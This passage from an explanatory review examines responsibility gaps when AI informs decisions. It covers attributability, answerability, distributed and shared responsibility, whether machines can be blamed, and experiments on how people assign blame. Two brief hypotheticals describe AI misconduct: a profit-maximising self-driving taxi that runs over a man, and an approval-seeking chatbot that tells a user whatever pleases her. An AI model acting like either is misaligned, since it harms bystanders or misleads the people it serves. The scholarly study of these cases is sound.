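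The remaining remedy is to keep value judgments out of the tool by having it supply only information. Zeiser thinks that this helps, but that descriptive tools can still make a decision less the user's own, because their developers have to decide what to measure, which data to collect and what counts as fair. He cites a study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who found that commercial programs for classifying faces by gender made the most errors with darker-skinned women. This could happen without anyone intending it, because the people who assembled the training data had not taken care to represent everyone.

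How someone establishes the facts can also express her character. For example, a cautious doctor might remove any mole with at least a 5% chance of being cancerous, but use a program that labels a mole "suspicious" only if the chance is 20% or more. For a mole with a 12% chance, the program reports nothing suspicious, and she leaves it alone. She chose the treatment herself, but the program's developers chose how much risk to accept, and she would not have accepted that much. Showing her the 12% would solve this problem, but she still would not know whose skin the program was trained on.

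### Relying on other people's judgments

One objection is that people have always relied on value judgments they did not make. A doctor who follows a professional guideline may never have asked why it classes a certain risk as acceptable. If her decision is still her own, Susan's seems to be too.

Zeiser accepts that some of this is unavoidable, since people also depend on scientists and witnesses. But he says machine learning may be worse because developers make value judgments at many stages, often by intuition rather than by a method they could write down. A guideline usually has named authors and includes at least some of the reasons for it, so a doctor who doubts it can look them up.

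This is a real difference, but not always one between people and machines. An experienced colleague may also judge by intuition and give reasons that don't explain what she did. Peters (2024) notes such similarities in *Living with Uncertainty* and thinks scientists can take responsibility for AI systems they cannot see inside, though this is disputed. A tool with published weights may also be easier to question than a guideline that a committee wrote in private.

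Susan could also say that she did make a value judgment when she decided that the company's tool deserved her trust. She hires on the company's behalf, so perhaps the decision should express the company's values rather than hers. This answer works if somebody at the company examined the weights and approved them. If the company bought the tool without asking about the weights, nobody there endorsed them, and the gap is larger than Zeiser's example suggests.

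The objection therefore shows that attributability gaps are common, not that they don't exist. Zeiser can accept this because he treats attributability as a matter of degree. On his view, a decision is more a person's own the better she understands the tool and the closer its values are to hers. He also says that whether a gap matters depends on the decision. Few people would mind if a recruiter had no personal view on how a tool sorted applications by date, but people might expect a judge to stand behind a prison sentence.

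### Too many people responsible

*AI and Responsibility* (Kiener, 2025) argues that harm caused by AI usually leaves too many people responsible, not too few. Kiener means responsibility as answerability. On his account, a person is answerable for a harm if she meets two conditions:

- She caused the harm or contributed to it.
- She already had a duty to guard against that kind of harm.

Kiener calls this strict answerability because a person can be answerable without having done anything wrong. She owes an explanation, but can avoid blame by showing that she was careful. Strict liability in law, by contrast, can make someone pay or face punishment even if she took every precaution.

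Kiener supports the idea with a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. He was driving carefully and could not have stopped in time. Kiener argues as follows:

1. Like every driver, he had a duty to guard against hitting people.
2. When someone fails to do what she had reason to do, the reason doesn't disappear. It becomes a reason to do the next best thing. For example, a parent who could not take her children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow.
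3. The driver took every precaution, but what the precautions were for, the child's safety, was still lost.
4. If he told the parents that the death was bad luck and had nothing to do with him, he would wrong them by showing disrespect.
5. The next best thing therefore includes answering to them: acknowledging his part, explaining what happened and assuring them that he had taken care.

Kiener offers this as the best explanation of such cases, not as a proof. Shoemaker, who distinguishes the same three kinds of responsibility as Zeiser, denies that the driver is answerable, because the accident did not reflect any judgment of his. Both the driver and a passenger in the lorry would owe the parents kindness, but the parents could demand an account of the precautions taken only from the driver. This difference supports Kiener against the possible objection that the driver owes them kindness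 rather than an answer.

With AI, many people meet both conditions. Kiener imagines a car whose software sometimes treats a brief gap in the fog as safe and speeds up, and whose owner has fitted tyres that grip badly on wet roads. Neither fault alone would have caused a crash, but together they do. The engineer and the owner are both answerable for the whole crash, because one person's responsibility does not shrink when others are responsible too. Someone who contributed more may have a stronger duty to answer, but a small contribution does not remove the duty.

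Kiener thinks this abundance creates a dilemma. Holding everyone answerable is impractical with dozens of engineers, testers, regulators and users, but picking out a few is arbitrary and unjust. One way out is for somebody to volunteer. Kiener (2022) had already argued that people in a suitable position can make themselves responsible for harm caused by AI just by saying so. Critics objected that nobody can create responsibility out of nothing. He can now reply that the volunteer was already answerable, and that by coming forward she allows others to hold her answerable without injustice.

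The dilemma seems less severe than Kiener suggests. He says it may be appropriate to approach the people with more responsibility first, and choosing them for that reason would not be arbitrary. The harder problem is that the people who contributed most may not volunteer, and outsiders may be unable to identify them.

### Who owes A's family an answer?

Suppose again that the senior clinician follows the ranking and A dies, but this time she had read the manual carefully and it did not mention the five-year horizon. She is probably not to blame. Kiener's conditions still apply to her, the developer and the hospital.

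| | Contribution | Relevant duty | What A's family could ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Chose the five-year horizon | To guard against misleading rankings | Why five years, and why does the manual not mention it? |
| Hospital | Bought the program and gave it to staff | To guard against unsuitable tools | Who tested it, and on what patients? |
| Clinician | Approved the ranking | To guard against unjustified refusals of care | Why did you trust it that night? |

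It is less clear here than in a road accident whether the condition about causing harm is met. In the invented figures used earlier, A had a 20% chance of survival without the bed and a 60% chance with it. If the bed never kills anyone who would have lived without it, then out of 100 patients like A, 80 would die without the bed, and the bed would have saved 40 of them. So if A dies without the bed, there is only a 50% chance that the bed would have prevented the death, and nobody may ever know whether the ranking made a difference.

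The clinician also could not have had a duty to guard against every patient's death, since two of the three patients had to go without the bed whatever she did. Kiener's account works better if the harm is defined as losing the bed because of a flawed ranking. Everyone listed in the table contributed to that harm and had a duty to guard against it.

The family might still not get the answer they want, because only the developer could justify the five-year horizon. If its staff picked that figure because it was convenient, or have all left, perhaps nobody can. For Kiener, answering may require no more than acknowledging one's part and apologising, so all three parties can do it. Zeiser wants the person who decides to be able to defend the values behind her decision. All three parties can therefore answer in Kiener's sense while the gap that worries Zeiser remains.

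### Is an answer enough?

Some people will feel that responsibility means more than an explanation from someone who did nothing wrong. They want to see somebody punished, but no one deserves it. The philosopher John Danaher calls this problem a retribution gap.

Kiener replies that a responsibility gap exists only where responsibility is both absent and needed. Nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, but nobody thinks this leaves a gap. He argues that if a society had a fair way of making people answer for harm, it is unclear why it would also need blame where no one was at fault. Blame can still follow if the answers reveal a fault. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) also puts answering before blame, which it considers only if the responsible person can neither justify nor excuse what she did.

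Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, is also doubtful about blame. Gogoshin accepts that responsibility gaps arise where people use AI, but denies that AI itself causes them or that they are unique to its use. Gogoshin reviews what philosophers think blame is for, including discouraging bad behaviour, teaching people to notice moral reasons, protesting against a wrong and repairing relationships, and argues that society can secure what really matters without blame. An inquiry into A's death could serve several of these purposes by getting the manual corrected, teaching the staff to ask about time horizons and showing the family that A mattered. It could not satisfy a wish to see someone suffer, but if everybody was careful, it would be unfair to make anyone suffer.

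Kiener's reply is weaker when people suspect that nobody was careful enough. An answer costs a company much less than a penalty, and a developer could explain itself to every bereaved family without changing the program. Many small lapses, none serious enough to blame anyone for, can also together cause a death. Answerability helps in such cases only if somebody can check the answers and act on them. It also meets only part of Sparrow's demand. He says that the relatives of people killed in war are entitled to know who is responsible and why the deaths happened, but he also wants someone whom a court could justly punish.

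### An older dispute

Oimann and Tollon think the debate has made little progress because it repeats an older dispute about what responsibility is. On one view, whether someone is responsible depends on facts about her, such as how much control she had, and blaming her is correct only if it fits those facts. On the other, people's practices of resenting, blaming and forgiving one another make someone responsible. Many philosophers trace this second view to P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment*.

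Oimann and Tollon sorted seven writers by the view of responsibility they seemed to assume. Two of them, Sparrow and Heather Roff, started from facts such as control and autonomy and believed in a responsibility gap. Three others, including Danaher and Himmelreich, started from similar facts but did not think those facts led to a gap. Daniel Tigard and Mark Coeckelbergh started from people's practices and saw no gap either, since practices can adapt to new machines. Oimann and Tollon found nobody who started from practices and believed in a gap.

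This explains why some of these authors do not address each other's arguments. New customs cannot create responsibility if it depends on control, while a lack of control does not settle the question if responsibility depends on customs. Each view has a well-known difficulty. If responsibility depends on customs, young children would seem to become responsible as soon as most adults blamed them. Defenders of this view reply that blame must also be fitting, but then they need to explain what makes it fitting without relying on control again.

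The diagnosis fits the argument about autonomous weapons better than the one about advice. Zeiser and Kiener both start from facts about the person, namely the values she endorsed or the harm she contributed to and her duties. They disagree because they ask about different kinds of responsibility. Agreement about Strawson would not settle whether the choice of Omar was Susan's.

### Which gap does each author accept?

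| Author | Gap accepted | What it would mean in the bed case |
|---|---|---|
| Matthias | Nobody is responsible for some actions of learning machines | A gap if the program keeps learning and no expert can check it |
| Sparrow | Nobody can fairly be punished for what autonomous weapons do | Human approval helps, but a problem remains if the clinician depends on the program's information |
| Zeiser | Decisions may not express the values of the people who make them | The clinician may be to blame, but the judgment about five years was not hers |
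| Kiener | None in answerability | The developer, the hospital and the clinician all owe A's family an answer |
| Gogoshin | Nobody may be a fitting target of blame, but this is neither new nor a threat to what matters | Preventing the next such death matters more than finding someone to blame |
| Oimann and Tollon | They take no position | It depends on whether control or people's practices come first |

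## Can the machine or the group bear part of the responsibility?

People who argue for a responsibility gap usually assume that a machine cannot be responsible and that individual people are the only other candidates. Some philosophers reject one of these assumptions. They would blame the machine, hold everyone in a network of people and machines responsible by default, or hold a group responsible as a whole.

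### Aristotle's conditions

Aristotle's account of voluntary action suggests four conditions for moral responsibility. The agent must be able to start the action, must not be acting under force, must know the circumstances, and must have deliberated and chosen.

An artificial moral adviser does badly by this standard. When Lena asks a chatbot whether to go to Maya's party, it replies because she asked, and its only information about the situation is what she typed. Whether it deliberates is harder to judge, because current language models can work through long arguments before they answer. But Aristotle held that people deliberate about how to reach ends they already want, and the chatbot probably does not want anything for Lena or Maya.

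If the adviser cannot be responsible, Lena cannot hand her responsibility to it. A good adviser may even increase her responsibility by removing an excuse. If the bed program showed on screen that its ranking counts only the next five years, the senior clinician could no longer say she didn't know.

### A ruthless taxi

*How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (Altehenger, Menges and Schulte, 2024) defends blame in the attributability sense, which requires much less of a machine. Suppose Abegail steps on your foot because someone pushed her, and Babila steps on it because she wants to hurt you. The pain is the same, but only Babila's action shows cruelty. To blame Babila in this sense is to judge her cruel and disapprove of what she did. This kind of blame leaves accountability and answerability aside. It doesn't require anger, and it doesn't imply that she deserves punishment or owes anyone an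 explanation.

Their main example compares two taxis. Travis, a human driver, cares only about profit. One night he finds a man lying in a narrow lane. Stopping would cost time and nobody is watching, so he runs the man over. Tesber, a self-driving taxi that has learned to maximise profit, does the same thing in the same situation. Altehenger and colleagues argue that if Travis is blameworthy, so is Tesber:

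1. An agent is blameworthy if its behaviour is explained by its lacking a desire for something right or good. (They take this from the philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, who add that a desire for something wrong or bad has the same effect.)
2. Machines can have desires.
3. Tesber's only desire on the road is for profit, so it has no desire to avoid killing people.
4. The missing desire explains why Tesber did not stop.
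5. Therefore Tesber is blameworthy.

The argument requires the machine to have desires, but not consciousness, emotions or moral judgments. Whether a machine can have desires depends on what a desire is. On one common view, to want something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about, and Tesber fits that description. On another, it is to have a learning system that reinforces whatever leads to the thing wanted. If Ella smiles when Louis gets a dance step right, and her smile makes him more likely to repeat the step, then on this view Louis wants her to smile. Many AI systems learn in a similar way. On a third view, to want something is to be disposed to feel pleasure at getting it. Altehenger and colleagues think this view leaves open whether machines can have desires, since nobody knows which physical processes produce feelings.

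The fourth step needs care because almost anything can be missing. Crops may fail because rain did not come, but nobody would say they failed because aliens did not make every creature immortal, even though that would have saved them. A missing cause explains an event only if it could easily have been present. Tesber's designers could easily have given it a desire to avoid killing. A toddler or a dog could not easily have had such a desire, so the argument does not make them blameworthy.

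This step implies that Tesber is blameworthy partly because its designers could easily have built it differently, which looks like a better reason to blame the designers. Altehenger and colleagues can blame both Tesber and the designers, since their argument doesn't excuse the designers.

The philosophers Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä object that engineers give robots their goals, so robots, like manipulated people, are not responsible. Altehenger and colleagues reply that a man made ruthless by a terrible childhood, or by evil neuroscientists who interfered with his brain, is still ruthless, even though it may be unfair to punish him. This reply is convincing for the kind of blame they defend, but it doesn't show that a machine could deserve punishment.

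Advisory tools are less promising candidates than taxis. The bed program applies a fixed formula and doesn't try to bring about one result rather than another, so it seems to have no desires on any of these views. A chatbot trained to win users' approval is more like Tesber. If it tells Lena whatever pleases her, it might count as wanting approval and lacking concern for Maya. But if it stopped learning when its training ended, the view that ties desire to a working learning system may imply that it no longer wants anything.

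Even if the argument succeeds, it does not fill the gap that worries Zeiser. He asks whether a decision expresses someone's value judgments, and Altehenger and colleagues avoid claiming that machines make any.

### What would blaming a machine achieve?

A machine does not suffer from blame, but Altehenger and colleagues think that blaming it can still be useful. People can use blame to protest against what happened, show that they take certain values seriously, and start a conversation about those values, with other people if not with the machine. For example, if A's family called the ranking program callous towards the young, the hospital might begin to discuss the five-year horizon.

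All this could be useful even if the program were not blameworthy. Altehenger and colleagues reply that people also want to know whether blame is fitting, just as they can ask whether a joke is funny as well as whether it would be polite to laugh.

The family could achieve the same things by blaming the people who chose the five-year horizon. Those people can reply and change the program, and calling the program callous could draw attention away from them. Altehenger and colleagues acknowledge that blaming machines does not replace incentives to make AI safe or schemes to compensate people it harms.

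### Small contributions that add up

Another proposal starts from the harm instead of from anyone's state of mind. In *Distributed Morality in an Information Society*, Floridi (2012) describes how actions that are morally neutral or negligible can add up to something good or bad. He compares this to knowledge. If one person knows only that either the car is in the garage or Jill has taken it, and another knows only that it is not in the garage, neither knows that Jill has the car, but together they can work it out. Similarly, a British bank gave charities 25p for every £100 customers spent on certain credit cards. Each purchase made almost no difference, but the cards linked to Oxfam raised £3 million between 1994 and 2007.

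Small contributions can add up to harm in the same way. Suppose ten people each add 1 unit of risk to a patient's care, and the patient is harmed if the total reaches 8. One person leaves a sentence out of the manual, another skips a test before buying the program, another shortens the staff training, and so on. The total is 10, so the patient is harmed.

If one or two of the ten had been more careful, the total would have been 9 or 8, which is still enough to cause the harm. Only three or more acting together could have prevented it. Each of the ten can therefore truthfully say that her own carelessness made no difference. If people were responsible only for harm they could have prevented alone, nobody would be responsible for this harm.

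Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, proposes a procedure for such cases. He models it on the way engineers train a neural network, by measuring the error in its output and adjusting the connections that produced it:

1. Identify the harm.
2. Identify everyone who contributed to it.
3. Treat each of them as equally and fully responsible, whatever they intended.
4. Correct what went wrong, reducing or withdrawing the responsibility of anyone who can show good reason.
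5. Repeat until the outcome is acceptable.

In the example, all ten people start out fully responsible. Suppose one of them shows that the hospital never used her part of the software. She contributed nothing, so the true total was nine, and the other nine people remain responsible. A second person could be cleared in the same way, but a third could not, because seven contributions would not have caused the harm. If three people say they contributed nothing, either at least one of them is wrong or the investigators have missed another contributor.

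### Three cyclists and four boats

People who did contribute may also have an excuse. Floridi illustrates this with two rulings by the Dutch Supreme Court. Dutch traffic rules let two cyclists ride side by side, but not three. In 1948 the court held all three cyclists in a group entirely responsible, including the two who had been riding legally until the third joined them, because any of them could easily have ended the violation. On one Dutch river, up to three boats could moor side by side. When a fourth joined them, the court held in 1931 that only the fourth was responsible, because the others would have been much harder to move.

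| What the ten contributors could do | Who stays responsible | Similar ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Any of them could easily have reduced the risk at any time | All ten | The cyclists |
| The first seven could not undo their part, and the last three knew that the total was already 7 | The last three | The boats |

The obvious objection is that it's unfair to hold people responsible for a harm they neither intended nor could have prevented. Floridi, whose aim is to prevent harm rather than to punish, accepts that this is sometimes tragic. In other cases, he thinks holding people responsible is fairer if everyone knows the rule in advance, because they can then watch themselves and each other.

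Advance notice helps cyclists more than it helps people who build and use software. A cyclist can easily count three riders, but the author of a manual may not know that a hospital she has never heard of has cut its training. Floridi also recognises that a successful executive can refuse to go along with something more easily than a young employee, and that the rule could make people too cautious. For example, a hospital might give up a useful program to avoid responsibility for its rare failures. He suggests incentives for taking reasonable risks, much as insurance protects people against liability.

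Naoe (2025) proposes spreading responsibility unevenly across a network of people and artefacts, according to people's roles. Naoe and Floridi may disagree less than it seems, because Floridi allows the shares to become unequal once people have explained themselves. Starting with equal shares also has a practical advantage. The developer usually knows far more than A's family about how the program came to count only five years, and under Floridi's procedure must produce that information to escape responsibility.

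Floridi's contributors can include machines, provided that they have some independence, interact with others and learn from the results. The bed program does not learn, so it would not qualify, but a program that updates itself from new cases might. Its responsibility seems to amount only to the need for someone to correct it. This is a much weaker idea than accountability, and people who deny that machines are moral agents can still accept it.

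### Teams and companies

People often hold a company responsible even when no single employee is to blame. A company has its own aims, money and ways of making decisions, all of which can outlast its staff. Altehenger and colleagues mention that Christian List and Migle Laukyte have argued, by analogy with groups, that some AI systems can be responsible too. If a company can be responsible despite being so unlike a person, perhaps a machine can be too, or a team of people and machines.

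The three clinicians and their program are unlike a company because they work together for only one night, own nothing as a team and have no shared policy to revise afterwards. The hospital is a lasting organization with its own property and policies. It can receive a complaint from A's family, pay compensation and stop using the program. So if any group is responsible for the decision about the bed, it is more plausibly the hospital, with the program as part of its procedures.

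The team can answer questions because it includes people, as a defender of team responsibility could point out, but the program adds nothing to that ability. A company's ability to answer similarly depends on the people who work for it.

Keles (2025), in *Distributed Virtue and the Phantom Agent*, argues that some AI systems are neither mere tools nor full moral agents, and that a combination of people and AI can bear responsibility and have character traits of its own. This may describe some failures well, such as a unit that becomes careless because its program gives so many false alarms that staff learn to ignore them, although no single clinician is a careless person. But it leaves open whom the family should approach.

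The link between person and machine can also be much closer. Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, consider imaginary devices, based on existing technology, that might help people whose psychiatric conditions make it hard to express their moral agency. They treat the person and the device as a coupled system, and argue that how well the device works can affect whether the person is fit to be held responsible. If a device that helped someone control his impulses broke down, he might be less responsible for what he did next. The device would have helped make him capable of bearing responsibility, without taking over any of it.

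People with unequal abilities already share responsibility. When a senior surgeon operates with a trainee, the surgeon usually bears more of it, because she can better foresee what might go wrong and because supervising is her job. A program can surpass a clinician in some ways, such as how many records it can take into account, but that alone doesn't give it a larger share of the responsibility. Greater ability increases a partner's responsibility only if that partner can be responsible in the first place. A thermometer, for example, is better than any nurse at measuring temperature, but nobody holds it responsible for a treatment.

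### Keeping responsibility among people

Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, argues for sharing responsibility widely, but only among human beings. For Buddeberg, being responsible includes justifying one's actions to everyone affected, with reasons those people can understand. Most philosophers hold that machines cannot be responsible because they lack freedom and cannot act for reasons, and Buddeberg accepts this view for present systems. On this view, a language model can write a justification, but it did not act for the reasons it gives.

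Buddeberg draws on the earlier philosophers Karl-Otto Apel and Iris Marion Young. Apel held that everyone who can take part in public discussion shares a responsibility to notice moral problems, discuss them and make sure that somebody is assigned to deal with them. Young, writing about sweatshops, argued that everyone who takes part in an unjust system, including consumers and even the exploited workers, shares responsibility for changing it, though people with more power have more to do. Buddeberg applies this to the badly paid workers who label data for AI systems. Users and citizens would share responsibility for these workers' conditions, even though most users have never heard of the workers.

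If everyone is responsible, each person may wait for someone else to act. This is a serious problem for such a broad view, and Floridi also warns of it. Buddeberg answers that shared responsibility includes making sure that particular people and institutions have particular duties. The European Union's AI Office is one institution set up for this purpose. Shared responsibility therefore comes before individual responsibility and does not replace it. In the hospital, every clinician who used the program would share a duty to ask who was checking it. Once the hospital had appointed someone, that person would also have her own duty.

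Buddeberg also thinks people should discuss whether they want machines that could bear responsibility, and opposes building them. Altehenger and colleagues ask only whether some machines already meet the conditions for a certain kind of blame. Both could be right, because a machine could be ruthless without being able to justify itself to anyone.

### Taking responsibility without being to blame

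Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, make a more specific proposal for medicine. They imagine a radiologist who suspects that a tumour is malignant. An AI system with a better record than his classifies the tumour as benign with high confidence, and nobody can see how it produced that result. Without the system, he would have trusted his own judgment, but he defers to it and doesn't recommend a biopsy, and the patient dies of cancer.

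Lang and colleagues do not think anyone is fully to blame for this death. They find four gaps in responsibility and want the people involved to fill them voluntarily. They build on Kiener's idea that people can make themselves responsible by saying they are, but divide the responsibility among several parties.

| Gap | What is missing | Who should take it on |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipatory | Someone to foresee where the tool will go wrong and prevent harm | Developers and their companies |
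| Explanatory | Someone to explain the tool's conclusion to the patient | Clinicians and hospitals |
| Retrospective | Someone to make amends for the harm | Clinicians and hospitals |
| Corrective | Someone to prevent the same error from happening again | Developers and their companies |

The radiologist might tell the family that he relied on a system that is rarely wrong, that doing so caused grave harm, and that he is sorry he failed the patient. The hospital might help with the family's costs, and the developer would study the error and try to improve the system. Lang and colleagues compare the developer's task to the response of a New York hospital, which introduced new checks before discharging patients after it sent home a 12-year-old boy who then died of sepsis. The checks were meant to protect future patients, but Lang and colleagues think the hospital also owed them to the boy and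 his family.

Some argue that people who build, buy or use a decision-support tool would be wrong to refuse responsibility for the errors it makes that nobody can explain, though they would not deserve blame for refusing. All of these people know beforehand that the tool will make some errors of this kind, and they choose it anyway.

This seems hard on the radiologist, who arguably ought to follow the more accurate system and then has to bear the burden of having done so. Lang and colleagues reply that people are sometimes morally required to do things they could not be blamed for not doing, and that sharing the burden makes it easier to bear.

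Their position is not entirely stable, because they say that people who adopt such a system and people who reject it are both culpably ignorant of something, but also that the radiologist is not to blame. These claims fit together best if he is responsible for choosing to rely on the system but not for its particular mistake. Accepting responsibility also does not always close a responsibility gap. A doctor who accepts the duty to explain a diagnosis still cannot explain a conclusion that nobody understands, though he can explain why he trusted the system.

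The proposal is also less relevant where the facts are available. The developer of the bed program knows that it counts only five years, and disclosing this is an ordinary duty rather than a voluntary sacrifice.

### Is responsibility a fixed sum?

If responsibility is a fixed sum, giving the program 30% leaves 70% for people. Compensation does work like this. If a court awards A's family £100,000 and the hospital pays £60,000, the developer owes £40,000. A program owns nothing, so if the court assigned it 30%, the family would receive £30,000 less unless someone else, such as an insurer, paid on its behalf.

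However, several people can each be fully to blame for the same act, as when two burglars carry off a safe that neither could lift alone. Floridi's procedure treats every contributor as fully responsible at first, and the Dutch court held each of the three cyclists entirely responsible. Kiener argues that answerability doesn't shrink either when several people share it.

Lang and colleagues have the opposite intuition about the radiologist. They think he should not bear all the blame, because he was working with the AI system. He is probably less to blame than a doctor who ignored an obvious tumour, but a simpler explanation is that he had good reason to believe the system. Relying on a faulty scanner with an excellent record would excuse him just as much, and nobody would say the scanner had taken on part of his blame.

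A machine can therefore reduce a person's blame by affecting what she knows or controls, whether or not the machine is itself responsible. If the senior clinician never opened the manual, she was negligent, and she would be just as negligent if the program could rightly be called callous.

Calling ten people "fully responsible" for one injury need only mean that none of them can escape responsibility by pointing to the other nine. It need not imply ten times as much blame as a single culprit would bear. How much blame or punishment each person deserves can still depend on what she did, what she knew and how easily she could have acted differently.

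Tasks can be divided more neatly than blame. If the developer agrees to correct the program, the hospital doesn't have to correct it too. But if the hospital knows that the developer has done nothing, it cannot keep using the program and say that the correction was the developer's job.

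## Whom do people blame, and do they feel less responsible?

A clinician may get a lot of blame without deserving any. Psychologists and economists study whom people blame, usually by describing a harm and asking who was responsible for it. Their experiments can't establish who is responsible, because most people could be mistaken about that, but they suggest what the senior clinician might face if A's family complained.

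### A mistake at the bank

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) report four studies with 1,801 participants, who read about a bank employee working on loan applications with one partner. For some participants the partner was a human colleague, and for others it was an AI system. The team made a mistake, and the story didn't show which of the two had caused it. Participants divided the responsibility on a slider from 0 to 100, with higher numbers assigning more to the employee. The employee was the participant in some versions and someone else in others.

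| Study | Employee | Mistake | Employee's share with a human colleague | Employee's share with an AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The participant | Discriminating against applicants | 40.8 | 47.8 |
| 2 | Someone else | Falsifying customers' finances | 51.4 | 64.6 |
| 2 | Someone else | Mixing up file numbers | 53.8 | 65.0 |
| 3 | The participant | Lending more than customers could repay | 48.5 | 58.9 |
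| 4 | The participant | Discriminating against applicants | 45.3 | 55.6 |
| 4 | Someone else | Discriminating against applicants | 55.1 | 64.1 |

In every comparison, participants gave the employee 7 to 13 points more responsibility when the partner was an AI system. Nyilasy and colleagues find this surprising, because people are usually quick to blame machines and slow to blame themselves. But participants still protected themselves. In Study 4, they gave themselves 8 to 10 points less than they gave an employee called Jo in the same position, whichever partner she had. In Study 1, even those paired with AI took slightly less than half the responsibility.

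The same figures show that people gave the AI a substantial share of the responsibility. The averages with an AI partner never went above 65, though anyone who thought of the AI as a mere tool should have put the slider close to 100. Answers also varied much more with an AI partner. For the falsified finances, the standard deviation was about 23 points, compared with 11 for two human colleagues. People mostly agreed that two colleagues should split the responsibility about evenly, but they did not agree on how a person and a machine should split it.

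### Does the AI have a choice?

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy, or how freely a team member seems able to choose. For example, people blame an employee less for a harmful policy if she was following strict orders. An AI system works within limits people set, so participants may have seen the human as the only one who could question the work or do it differently.

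In Study 2, participants also used sliders to compare the employee's autonomy with the partner's. The employee scored about 71 when working with AI and 53 when working with a colleague. In a statistical analysis, this difference accounted for 5.3 points of the 12.2-point overall effect, a little under half.

Two other explanations had less support. One was that AI threatens employees' self-worth, which might make them claim ownership of the work, including its mistakes. But participants in Study 3 felt no more threatened by an AI partner than by a human one. The other was that people think AI lacks a mind. Participants in Study 4 did see less of a mind in the AI, but this did not explain how they divided responsibility.

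The evidence for autonomy is still indirect. Participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility, so those who held the employee mostly responsible may have rated her autonomy higher to justify that answer. A better test would vary her autonomy in the story, for instance by telling some participants that the bank required employees to accept the AI's decisions, but none of the four studies did this.

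Nyilasy and colleagues also did not preregister the studies, meaning they did not publicly commit to their predictions and analyses before collecting the data. The result of Study 1 was only just statistically significant (p = 0.036). The later results were much stronger and all in the same direction, so the basic effect is unlikely to be due to chance. But every story concerned loans at an imaginary bank, so the effect may not apply to other kinds of decisions.

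### Selfish advice and real punishment

Decision-support tools are usually advisers rather than partners. American lawyers have already been fined between $1,000 and $15,000 for trusting AI advice. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) tested whether people punish someone less for a selfish decision if an adviser recommended it, and whether it matters if the adviser is an AI system.

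They first had 60 people choose between keeping 100 points, worth £4, and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a programme that offsets carbon emissions. Before choosing, some of these decision-makers read advice from either a person or GPT-4. The advice favoured either the selfish option or the generous one.

Another 633 people, a representative sample of Americans, then judged the possible combinations of advice and choice. They learned which option the adviser had recommended and whether the adviser was human, but did not read the advice. Each had 70 points and could spend up to 20 on punishment. Every point spent took 3 points from the decision-maker. The researchers chose 10% of the judges at random and carried out one of their decisions, so punishment could cost both the judge and the decision-maker real money.

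On average, the judges spent 5.4 points punishing a selfish choice made without advice, 4.3 points if the decision-maker had followed selfish advice, and 6.1 points if the decision-maker had ignored advice to be generous. The decision-maker would lose about 16, 13 and 18 points, respectively. The judges therefore treated selfish advice as a partial excuse, but judged selfishness more harshly when the decision-maker had been advised to be generous. It made no detectable difference whether the adviser was a person or an AI system, although Leib and colleagues had expected human advice to have the larger effect in both cases.

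The judges also divided responsibility between the decision-maker and the adviser on a scale from 0 (all the decision-maker's) to 100 (all the adviser's), with 50 as an equal split.

| What the decision-maker did | Human adviser's share | AI adviser's share |
|---|---|---|
| Followed selfish advice | 37.8 | 35.7 |
| Followed generous advice | 37.5 | 35.0 |
| Was selfish against advice | 15.9 | 16.6 |
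| Was generous against advice | 18.0 | 18.4 |

People always assigned most of the responsibility to the decision-maker. When the decision-maker followed the advice, they assigned 2 or 3 points more to a human adviser than to an AI adviser. This agrees with the bank studies, where people also assigned more responsibility to a human who worked with a machine, but the difference here is much smaller.

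The lower half of the table suggests that people used the scale rather loosely. The judges gave 16 to 18 points to advisers who had recommended the opposite of what happened, even though such advisers seem to bear no responsibility for it. Some judges may have avoided the end of the scale. The increase of about 20 points when the decision-maker followed the advice is probably a better guide to how much responsibility people transfer to an adviser.

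The judges assigned slightly different responsibility but identical punishment. Leib and colleagues suggest that the difference in responsibility was too small to be worth paying for. The wording could also matter, because the judges divided responsibility between both parties but could punish only the decision-maker. Leib and colleagues had preregistered their predictions about punishment but treated the responsibility question as exploratory, so the difference of 2 or 3 points needs to be replicated. The offence was also mild, and 155 of the 633 judges never punished anybody. People might react differently to advice that led to a death.

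### A steering wheel that vibrates

People also hold very simple AI systems responsible. In the main experiment of *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023), 746 people read about a driver whose car had an AI assistant that could warn of danger by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. The assistant was either active or inactive, and the car either crashed or didn't. Participants then rated how much they agreed that the driver and the assistant were each responsible, from −100 (completely disagree) to 100 (completely agree).

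| Change when the assistant was active | Driver | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The car crashed | 28 points lower | 47 points higher |
| The car did not crash | 43 points lower | 137 points higher |

After a crash, people still rated the driver's responsibility 68 points higher than the active assistant's. When there was no crash, they gave the two about equal credit. It made no difference whether the assistant spoke or vibrated. People described the assistant as a tool even though they held it partly responsible.

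The assistant got much more credit than blame. This may be because a warning helps explain why a crash did not happen, while a crash despite a warning suggests that the driver failed to act on it. If the same is true in hospitals, a program could get much of the credit when patients recover, while clinicians get most of the blame when patients die.

In a follow-up with 194 people, Longin and colleagues used the same crash stories but no longer called the assistant AI. Participants then assigned no more responsibility to an active tool than to an inactive one. The AI label alone therefore seems to lead people to hold a device partly responsible, although this compares two separate groups of participants. It is less clear that the label makes people hold the driver less responsible. Participants rated the driver's responsibility 17 points lower when the ordinary tool was active. This drop was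 not significant in the researchers' main analysis, but it is not very different from the 28-point drop in the AI version.

### Why do the studies seem to disagree?

The AI assistant makes the driver seem less responsible, while the AI partner makes the bank employee seem more responsible. These results are compatible because the researchers made different comparisons. Longin and colleagues compared a driver who had an active AI assistant with one who had no working assistant, whereas Nyilasy and colleagues compared an employee who had an AI partner with one who had a human partner.

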